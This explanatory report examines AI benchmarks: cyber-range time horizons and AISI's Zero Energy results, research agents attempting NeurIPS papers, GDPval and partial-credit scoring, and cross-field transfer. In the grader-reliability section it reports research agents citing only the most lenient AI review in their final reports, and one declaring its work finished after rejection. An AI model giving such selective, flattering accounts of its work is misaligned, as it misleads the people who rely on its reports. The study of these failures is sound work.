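### How fast the length of security tasks is growing

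AISI also estimates time horizons for its narrow tasks, using an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes of a human expert's time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

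How far they exceeded them is uncertain, because the tasks weren't long enough to measure it. Only six take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. When it left out each model in turn to test how much the February figure depended on any one of them, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

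A model's measured horizon also depends on how much text it may process. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when a separate study by Lyptus Research raised the limit from 2 million tokens to 10 million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That study found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups used different tasks and success rates, but both found a doubling time of roughly half a year or less.

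### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier range, The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way through it, as the designers of The Last Ones had. A model therefore had to search without any guarantee that a solution existed.

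AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run that finished, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher than that. The range can no longer show which of the two is more capable, but GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper, with a median cost of $168 per successful run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

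AISI saw both models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its ranges before. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, also found a large gain on a different benchmark, which uses real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the benchmark's 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The conditions on Zero Energy differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the models' public versions. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, no cloud systems and nobody watching for intruders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up,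 but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The test gives strong evidence that the models can plan and carry out a long technical task, but no evidence about whether they could do so unnoticed.

### Training on tests, and the judgement that remains

Both fields suit training with verifiable rewards. A program can run a patch's tests or check a submitted flag, then reset the code or the practice network for another attempt. Nobody has to read the work, so a model can practise many thousands of times.

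Cognition's reward for SWE-2 also takes account of cost:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ sets how much cost matters at a given effort level. If λ were 0.05 per dollar, a successful attempt would score 0.90 if it cost $2 and 0.70 if it cost $6, while a failed attempt that cost $2 would score −0.10. SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on coding, and Cognition says the further training added 5 or 6 points on many benchmarks.

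The faults OpenAI found in benchmarks would do more damage in training. A test that checks too little rewards unfinished work, and a test that requires a name the task doesn't state rewards guessing what the original programmer wrote. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to help tighten its automatic checks. Security puzzles have less of this problem, since a model that reports the right flag has nearly always found it. It is unclear, however, how much security practice the leading models have had. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers their skill increasingly a by-product of general gains.

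Tests don't cover many of the decisions an experienced engineer makes. Two patches may pass the same tests even though one adds a special case and the other simplifies the design, and which is better depends on what the project will need in two years. Tests also don't determine how much to change. In the online shop, the agent could fix the rounding error and still have to decide whether refunds were part of the job. METR's maintainers rejected working patches for similar reasons, but their decisions are slower and more expensive to collect than test results.

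Defending a network calls for similar choices. In a two-week trial, AISI had several models look for faulty settings in a test copy of its research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. Models can practise finding such faults because somebody can confirm whether a setting is unsafe. But a setting that looks like a mistake may exist because another team's software depends on it, and changing it could stop that team's work. The NCSC now advises organisations to install security updates on internet-facing systems within hours, which leaves less time to find out what an update might break.

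## Scientific research and professional work: long work that must be judged

A program can check whether a patch passes its tests or whether an agent has taken control of a practice network, but not whether a new explanation of a disease is right or whether a company should follow a memo's advice to buy a competitor. Nobody knows a research result in advance, and confirming one can take years. The memo's advice may look good or bad after the purchase, but nobody will see what would have happened if the company had not bought the competitor.

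Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Last Exam* that a correct piece of professional work may be a spreadsheet, a report, a design or a video, so no single method of comparison fits them all. Researchers therefore often ask experts to grade a model's work by comparing it with a professional's, marking it against a rubric, or reviewing it as they would a colleague's. The grade can improve because the model reasons better or because it makes neater slides.

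### Answering a science question and doing research

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote them to be hard even for a skilled person from another field who has web access. The question about excited hydrogen atoms is of this kind. Each question has four options, and a program checks the chosen answer.

The research part of OpenAI's FrontierScience has 60 open-ended problems like those a scientist might meet during a project. A model grades each answer against a 10-point rubric written for that problem, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least 7 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* gives OpenAI's results on both tests from March 2026.

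| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience, research part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.4 got about 14 of the 198 GPQA questions wrong, so the test could show little further improvement. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 by less than one question on GPQA, but by about five problems on FrontierScience.

The 60-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores does not measure how much harder research is than answering questions, because the two benchmarks are scored differently. Random guessing on GPQA is right a quarter of the time, while a FrontierScience answer that earns 6 points out of 10 gets no credit. FrontierScience also tests only part of research, since someone else has chosen each problem and the rubric already defines what a good answer contains.

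Mathematics is a partial exception to the lack of automatic checks, because a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians can check other proofs. A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, such as those Paul Erdős left, because nobody has published one. Solving such a problem is therefore strong evidence of reasoning, but it does not test whether the model can find a problem worth solving. Terminal-Bench-Science can include data analysis but not laboratory experiments, because the agent works only by typing commands.

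### Two unpublished papers

A more demanding test gives an agent a real research question and several days to answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The people who had spent months on each question graded the agents' papers.

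One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was prepared for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 to spend on its own tokens, further credits for experiments, its own computer and web access.

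The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

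The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

The authors said the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests that could not settle whether they were right. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. This was a mistake in reasoning as well as in judgement.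 Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail.

The agents failed despite receiving feedback. Other models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not start again. An agent can respond to a critical review by rewording a sentence, but someone has to change the code before a failing software test will pass.

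The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half their token budget, and one declared its work finished hours before the deadline although its reviewer had just rejected the paper. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent instead used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had little to spend on larger experiments once it had found a candidate solution. It did find a real-world dataset, while the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

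Two papers are a small sample, and the study has other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's core team have argued that AI is unlikely to begin runaway self-improvement soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. These problems probably did not decide the outcome, since the agents' own reviewer also recommended rejection. But that reviewer read only bad papers, so the study does not show whether it would have recognised a good one.

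The same group had earlier given a similar harness to an older model, Opus 4.6, which built and published an iPhone app without help. The length of the task alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failure in research. The co-authors disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, and these runs don't show how those would do.

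### GDPval's blind comparisons

OpenAI's benchmark for professional work, *GDPval* (2025), compares models directly with people. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals based each task on something they had produced at work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. The work products include sales presentations, accounting spreadsheets and production diagrams, according to Techzine.

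The model gets a single prompt and delivers a finished piece of work. An expert in the field then compares it with the professional's version without knowing which is which, as AI World's *Beyond coding tests* (2025) explains. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work as better or equally good. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* and the outlet's article on GPT-5.4 give these scores:

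| Model | Released | Better than or equal to the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |

OpenAI's chart of the results represents human experts with a line at 50%, which is too low because the score counts ties as successes. If two equally good accountants did the same tasks and graders called 20% of the comparisons ties, each accountant would win 40% and score 60%. GPT-5.4 is well above 60% too, but a score of 55% would not show that a model had matched the professionals.

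A comparison also combines different qualities into one verdict. In the first results, from September 2025, OpenAI said that Claude Opus 4.1 tended to stand out for appearance and formatting, while GPT-5 led in expertise and accuracy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead of GPT-5 overall, matching or beating the professional in nearly half of the tasks. Some of the later improvement may likewise be in formatting. When OpenAI had people compare presentations by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, they preferred GPT-5.4's 68% of the time, partly because they looked better.

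The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. Experts preferred the professional's version to GPT-5.4's in 17% of comparisons, but a slightly dull report and one with a ruinous error would each count as one loss.

### What a good brief leaves out

The graders rated 89% of the 220 published tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional work. A fair comparison needs well-specified tasks, since otherwise the model and the professional might produce different things and both be right. But this also limits the result to such tasks. OpenAI itself claimed that GPT-5.2 performed at or above expert level on "well-specified tasks".

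Suppose a finance director writes to an analyst, "The board is asking why margins are down. Can you put something together for Thursday?" The analyst has to find out which margins the board means and what period to compare them with. Two sales reports may disagree, and the board may want a plan more than an explanation. A brief of the kind GDPval uses would attach the right report, name the two quarters and ask for five slides, so its writer would already have made most of the choices that require judgment.

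Snorkel AI's *GDPval* notes that the benchmark leaves out two parts of real jobs, revising work over several drafts and working through an ambiguous request before the task begins. Snorkel AI benefits from pointing this out because it sells an extended version of GDPval, but OpenAI has named the same limitation.

Some benchmarks include part of this work. The 480 tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works in a simulated workplace with the files and software that a person would use, and it has to find the relevant material itself. In January 2026 the best agent succeeded in 24.0% of tasks on its first attempt.

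GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, consists of longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed its predecessor while using 22% fewer output tokens, so the gain did not come simply from writing more. However, longer projects do not necessarily have vaguer briefs, and outsiders cannot read these briefs because the benchmark is internal.

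### Turning real work into something a program can check

Sun and colleagues tried instead to do without expert graders. More than 250 professionals contributed projects from their own work, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The resulting benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and the researchers have published about a tenth of the tasks. For each task, a program compares the agent's files with a reference version. If a task needs a model as judge, for example because the output is a video, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the output instead of giving a general assessment.

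To make this possible, the researchers had to choose tasks with a definite target. Their example of an unsuitable task is "Design an RPG game with monsters". A suitable one is to reproduce a particular existing game with a named tool, because a program can compare the two games' maps, characters and events. Copying the game could take just as long as designing one, but its original designer has already decided what it should be like, which makes the problem well structured in Simon's terms.

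Even so, the tasks were hard. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge more than poor execution. The agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software that a professional would choose. Carrying out the later steps more accurately would not fix this failure of recall, judgement or both.

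### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Scores for professional work depend heavily on whether the grader gives partial credit for unfinished or flawed work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 95% with partial credit, but only about 36% (0.95²⁰) if an attempt must meet all 20 criteria to count.

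The 36% pass rate assumes that the model meets or misses each criterion independently. With the same 95% average, a model that missed exactly one criterion on every attempt would never pass, while a model that met every criterion on 95% of the tasks and none on the rest would pass 95% of the time. A customer who sees only the average cannot tell these models apart.

Agents' Last Exam reports both measures. In June 2026, the agent with the highest overall pass rate, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 38.1% of the easiest tasks, and its average partial score on them was 64.7%. It fully passed none of the hardest tasks, and its average partial score on those was 11.2%. The table shows later results from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 of the benchmark.

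| Model | Full passes | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (in Codex) | 29.5% | 58.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.2% | 54.4% |

MiniMax M3.1 Flash scores more than 10 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on partial credit but slightly lower on full passes. It seems to get further into tasks it doesn't finish. OpenAI used the partial score when it claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this benchmark, so the claim doesn't show which model completes more tasks.

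GPT-6 Astra also has two sets of scores. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported 59.3% at its launch. That must be the partial score, because another Snorkel AI page gives a pass rate of 34.2%, apparently for the original set of 152 public tasks. On version 1.1, which has 122 tasks, the pass rate is 42.6%. Both pass rates work out to 52 tasks passed. The new version most likely dropped tasks that Astra had failed, so the higher pass rate is not evidence that the model or its harness got better.

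All-or-nothing scoring suits legal work because a court is unlikely to excuse an invented citation, even if all the others are real. A submission passes Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, only if it meets every requirement, so one invented citation is enough to fail it.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed this benchmark at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. The difference in pass rates could come from a small difference in accuracy on each criterion. If a task passes only when it meets all 20 independent criteria, a model that meets each one 92% of the time passes 19% of tasks, and one that meets each 95% of the time passes 36%. That gain would still matter to a law firm, which would have about a fifth fewer submissions to repair.

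Strict scoring can also show how much work remains in a field that looks nearly solved. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on the company's internal test of investment-banking spreadsheets. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* shows the newer GPT-6 Astra leading MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-designed financial models, with a pass rate of 15.8%. The tasks differ, so the scoring explains only part of the gap.

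The more useful measure depends on who handles the work next. An analyst who will check and finish a spreadsheet anyway saves time with one that is 90% right, if the errors are easy to find. The pass rate is more useful when the spreadsheet goes directly to a client.

### How reliable the graders are

Experts often disagree about the quality of research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees separately review some of its submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, or about half of the papers it accepts.

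Passing peer review is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good research, particularly if the AI's developers submitted many papers and reported only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders partly for this reason. They know the question far better than a typical reviewer, but there are few of them and each review takes days.

Random disagreement among graders matters less in a large benchmark because it tends to cancel out. With one comparison for each of GDPval's 220 published tasks, a score of 83% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The rise from 70.9% to 83.0% is too large to be due to chance, but the one-point difference between GPT-5.4 and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 82.0%, could be. A preference that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive slides, doesn't cancel out however many tasks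 there are.

Expert grading is also expensive, so many benchmarks use a model to apply a rubric that experts wrote. Like human graders, models can disagree. The two agents in the NeurIPS experiment sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily. Both agents cited the favourable review in their final reports.

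A rubric narrows the judge's task, but small errors can still add up under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model judge marks each criterion correctly 97% of the time and a submission meets all 20 criteria. The judge would pass it only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). It would pass a submission that misses one criterion less than 2% of the time, because it would have to get that criterion wrong and all the others right. A low pass rate can therefore partly reflect the judge's errors, unless someone rechecks the failures.

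One remedy is to let the judge act in the same environment as the agent and verify the work there, as *DAYJOB* does. To grade a credit memo, for example, such a judge could open the borrower's accounts and recalculate a ratio. This should help with facts and figures, but the judge would still have to decide whether the memo's recommendation is sensible.

### Benchmark gains and business use

If professionals find a model more useful, they should use it more. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* sorted GDPval's tasks by department, such as engineering or marketing, and measured how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GPT-5.5 in each. It then compared those gains with the growth in the share of each department's requests that went to OpenAI's large reasoning models.

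Across 19 departments, the correlation between benchmark gains and growth in use was 0.34. Differences in benchmark gains therefore account for about 12% of the variation in growth in use (0.34 squared). With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.7, and the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI says that benchmarks may help to forecast use but do not capture everything that influences it.

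A weak correlation doesn't show that GDPval is a poor test, since prices, training or a manager's instructions can also increase a department's use. People may take months to discover what a new model can do, and GPT-6 came out only two months after GPT-5.6.

The same study found a much clearer overall trend between 20 April and 22 November, when weekly requests to large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Businesses are evidently giving these models more to do, and technical departments use them most. But the figures count requests rather than finished work, so someone who has to ask four times for a usable memo adds more to the total than someone who gets it on the first try.

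## Whether one ability serves all four fields

A law firm reading about a model's coding scores may wonder whether they tell it anything about legal work. They do if the same ability produces both. Companies often encourage this view by presenting gains in software, cybersecurity, science and professional work as results of one improvement in reasoning. The argument can run as follows:

1. Long tasks in all four fields need the same component skills: keeping track of the state of the work, choosing the next step, checking results and recovering from errors.
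2. Training improves these skills in general, not only for the kind of task a model practises.
3. A lack of these skills is the main thing that limits models in each field.
4. So when training makes a model better in one field, the model also gets better in the others.

Developers rarely state the third premise, but the argument depends on it. A junior doctor who learns to plan and check her work more carefully still cannot diagnose a disease she has never heard of.

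### The skills the fields share

Looking for a security hole is much like debugging. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model testing one hypothesis after another about a program's weaknesses, much as an agent would when tracing a one-cent error in an online shop.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examines tasks that the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code failed before extra training and solved afterwards. The model had failed by losing a requirement, testing too narrowly, breaking something that used to work, or checking the result against an unreliable standard. A financial analyst can make the same four mistakes. She might forget that the board wanted quarterly figures, test a formula on only one row, overwrite a cell that another sheet uses, or compare her total with a report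 that is wrong.

But "checking" can cover different skills. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could repair faulty processors but did not test their research ideas properly.

Some work also depends on skills missing from the list. OSWorld is a benchmark in which a model operates a computer from screenshots. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better planning would not have prevented those failures. The first premise is therefore most convincing for software and cybersecurity, and less so for research and professional work.

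### Training in one field and testing in another

The most direct test of the second premise is to train a model in one field and test it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 downloadable reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not extend to other fields. Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on the same maths problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions and another through GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

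| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

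Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, which is good evidence that some of what the model learned was not specific to mathematics. Training by imitation lowered the same score by 8 points, so transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. The medical score rose by less than 3 points, perhaps because those questions depend more on facts that cannot be learned by practising mathematics.

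The huge gains in planning deserve less weight. A model that has only been pretrained often doesn't answer in the form a test expects, and both kinds of training may have corrected that. These gains also distort the study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. The index for reinforcement learning was 79.6%, but it falls to about 15% when calculated from the published scores without ACPBench. Another imitation-trained copy scored 741.5%, mostly because its mathematics scores had barely improved.

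Later experiments also found transfer, though with limits. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied both the requests used to train small models and the way the models earned rewards, and neither made much difference to gains in maths and code. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the responses, improved those scores nearly as much as training on maths problems with checked answers.

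Both kinds of practice may have improved a general skill, or they may have made the models use what they had learned in pretraining more reliably, as rewarding the structure of a chain of thought seemed to do for Qwen3-4B. If the second explanation is right, a gain would carry over only to fields that pretraining had already covered well. The experiment did not include long agent tasks.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses the changes that training in each field would make to a model's weights to estimate how much training in one field helps another. The estimated benefit to other fields varied sharply with the field the model practised. In some fields, the model had plenty to learn, but little of it helped elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with a single ability that practice in any field would improve equally.

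For long tasks, the best evidence comes from within one field, software. After training on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20.0 percentage points. Its training had not used two of the three harnesses in these tests, so it had learned more than how to use one set of tools. On SWE-Marathon, where each task is to build a program that takes hours to write, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

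None of those benchmarks tests legal, financial or laboratory work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most openly published work of this kind trains models in one field, typically code or mathematics, and reports gains in that same field. There is therefore little public evidence on whether training a model on long coding tasks improves its legal memos.

### Claims by Anthropic and OpenAI

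Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview as an example of transfer. Carlini and colleagues say that the company did not explicitly train the model's security skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had the older Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of them), and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

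Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit development. That supports Anthropic's account of how much the model improved, but the only evidence for its explanation of why is the company's own statement. A model that was "not explicitly trained" could still have had a great deal of practice at repairing insecure code. Even if the explanation is right, software and cybersecurity are the closest pair among the four fields, so the case is weak evidence about law or biology.

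OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) attributes the model's gains on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, to stronger general reasoning that carries over to coding, data analysis and experimental design. It gives the plausible explanation that mathematics requires a model to follow many steps, keep quantities consistent and avoid small errors that compound. According to the technology site CIOL, Aidan Clark, a research lead at OpenAI, said these abilities also matter for financial modelling and forecasting.

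OpenAI did not present an experiment in which a gain in mathematics caused a gain elsewhere. The scores CIOL lists all rose between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but by very different amounts. The score rose from 17.6% to 52.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and from 50.8% to 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. One underlying improvement could have produced both changes, since benchmarks differ in how sensitive they are to it. But predicting the software engineering gain from the puzzle gain alone would have led to a large overestimate.

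### One factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern with a single general factor, g. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this sense refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model could therefore be good at all four kinds of work without having a general ability.

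Benchmark scores for language models do show strong correlations. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks by giving each model a single capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 50% and one with 160 should score 73%. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Its predictions match the actual scores well, which the assumption does not guarantee.

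Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicted its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicted its rank on another coding test.

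Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for differences between models that a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the remaining variation. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second explained much less and was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at operating computers and acting as agents but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude.

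The *ADELE technical blog* describes two other analyses, both from 2023. One found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the other found only one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

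A more serious problem is that models improve over time for many reasons. In this invented example, two companies each release a model in 2025 and another in 2026.

| Model | Coding score | Legal score |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, 2025 | 40% | 20% |
| Company B, 2025 | 30% | 30% |
| Company A, 2026 | 80% | 60% |
| Company B, 2026 | 70% | 70% |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.88, and a single component explains 94% of the variation. But in each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at law, so a law firm choosing between the 2026 models by their coding scores would pick the one that is worse at law. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks tend to be higher when the results cover models with a wide range of release dates.

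### Uneven progress

If one shared ability determined how well models did, we would expect broadly similar progress across fields. METR tested this in July 2025 by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

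The four fields may rely on the same ability even if models perform better in some than in others. Inaccurate clicking could hold a model back at computer use while its planning improves as fast there as in the other fields. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap is a delay of just under two years.

METR also found that Tesla's self-driving software was improving more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. But that software is built by a separate company for a different purpose, so it is a poor test of whether a language model's abilities carry over from one field to another. The estimates for several benchmarks are also noisy, and models have since improved greatly. METR still expects large differences between fields. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders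 of magnitude, and that METR's own tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The arrival of reasoning models offers another test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends on four measures and finds that progress sped up on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models.

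These three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have focused their training. Epoch therefore cautions that other fields may not have accelerated as much. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it also involves writing code. It gives models only five attempts to submit a working program and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. However, Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

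Differences between companies' models also suggest that training choices matter. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Claude models have usually scored above their general score in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of it in mathematics. These indices can show which subject a model is relatively good at, but not which subject has progressed faster, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

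The most recent evidence comes from GDPx, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model overall at launch and came first in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. But Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and narrowly in software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science. Nearly every model scored zero in law and finance.

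By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls Astra bad at software engineering. If one ability determined success in every field, the best model overall should not be obviously weak in the field where models can practise most easily.

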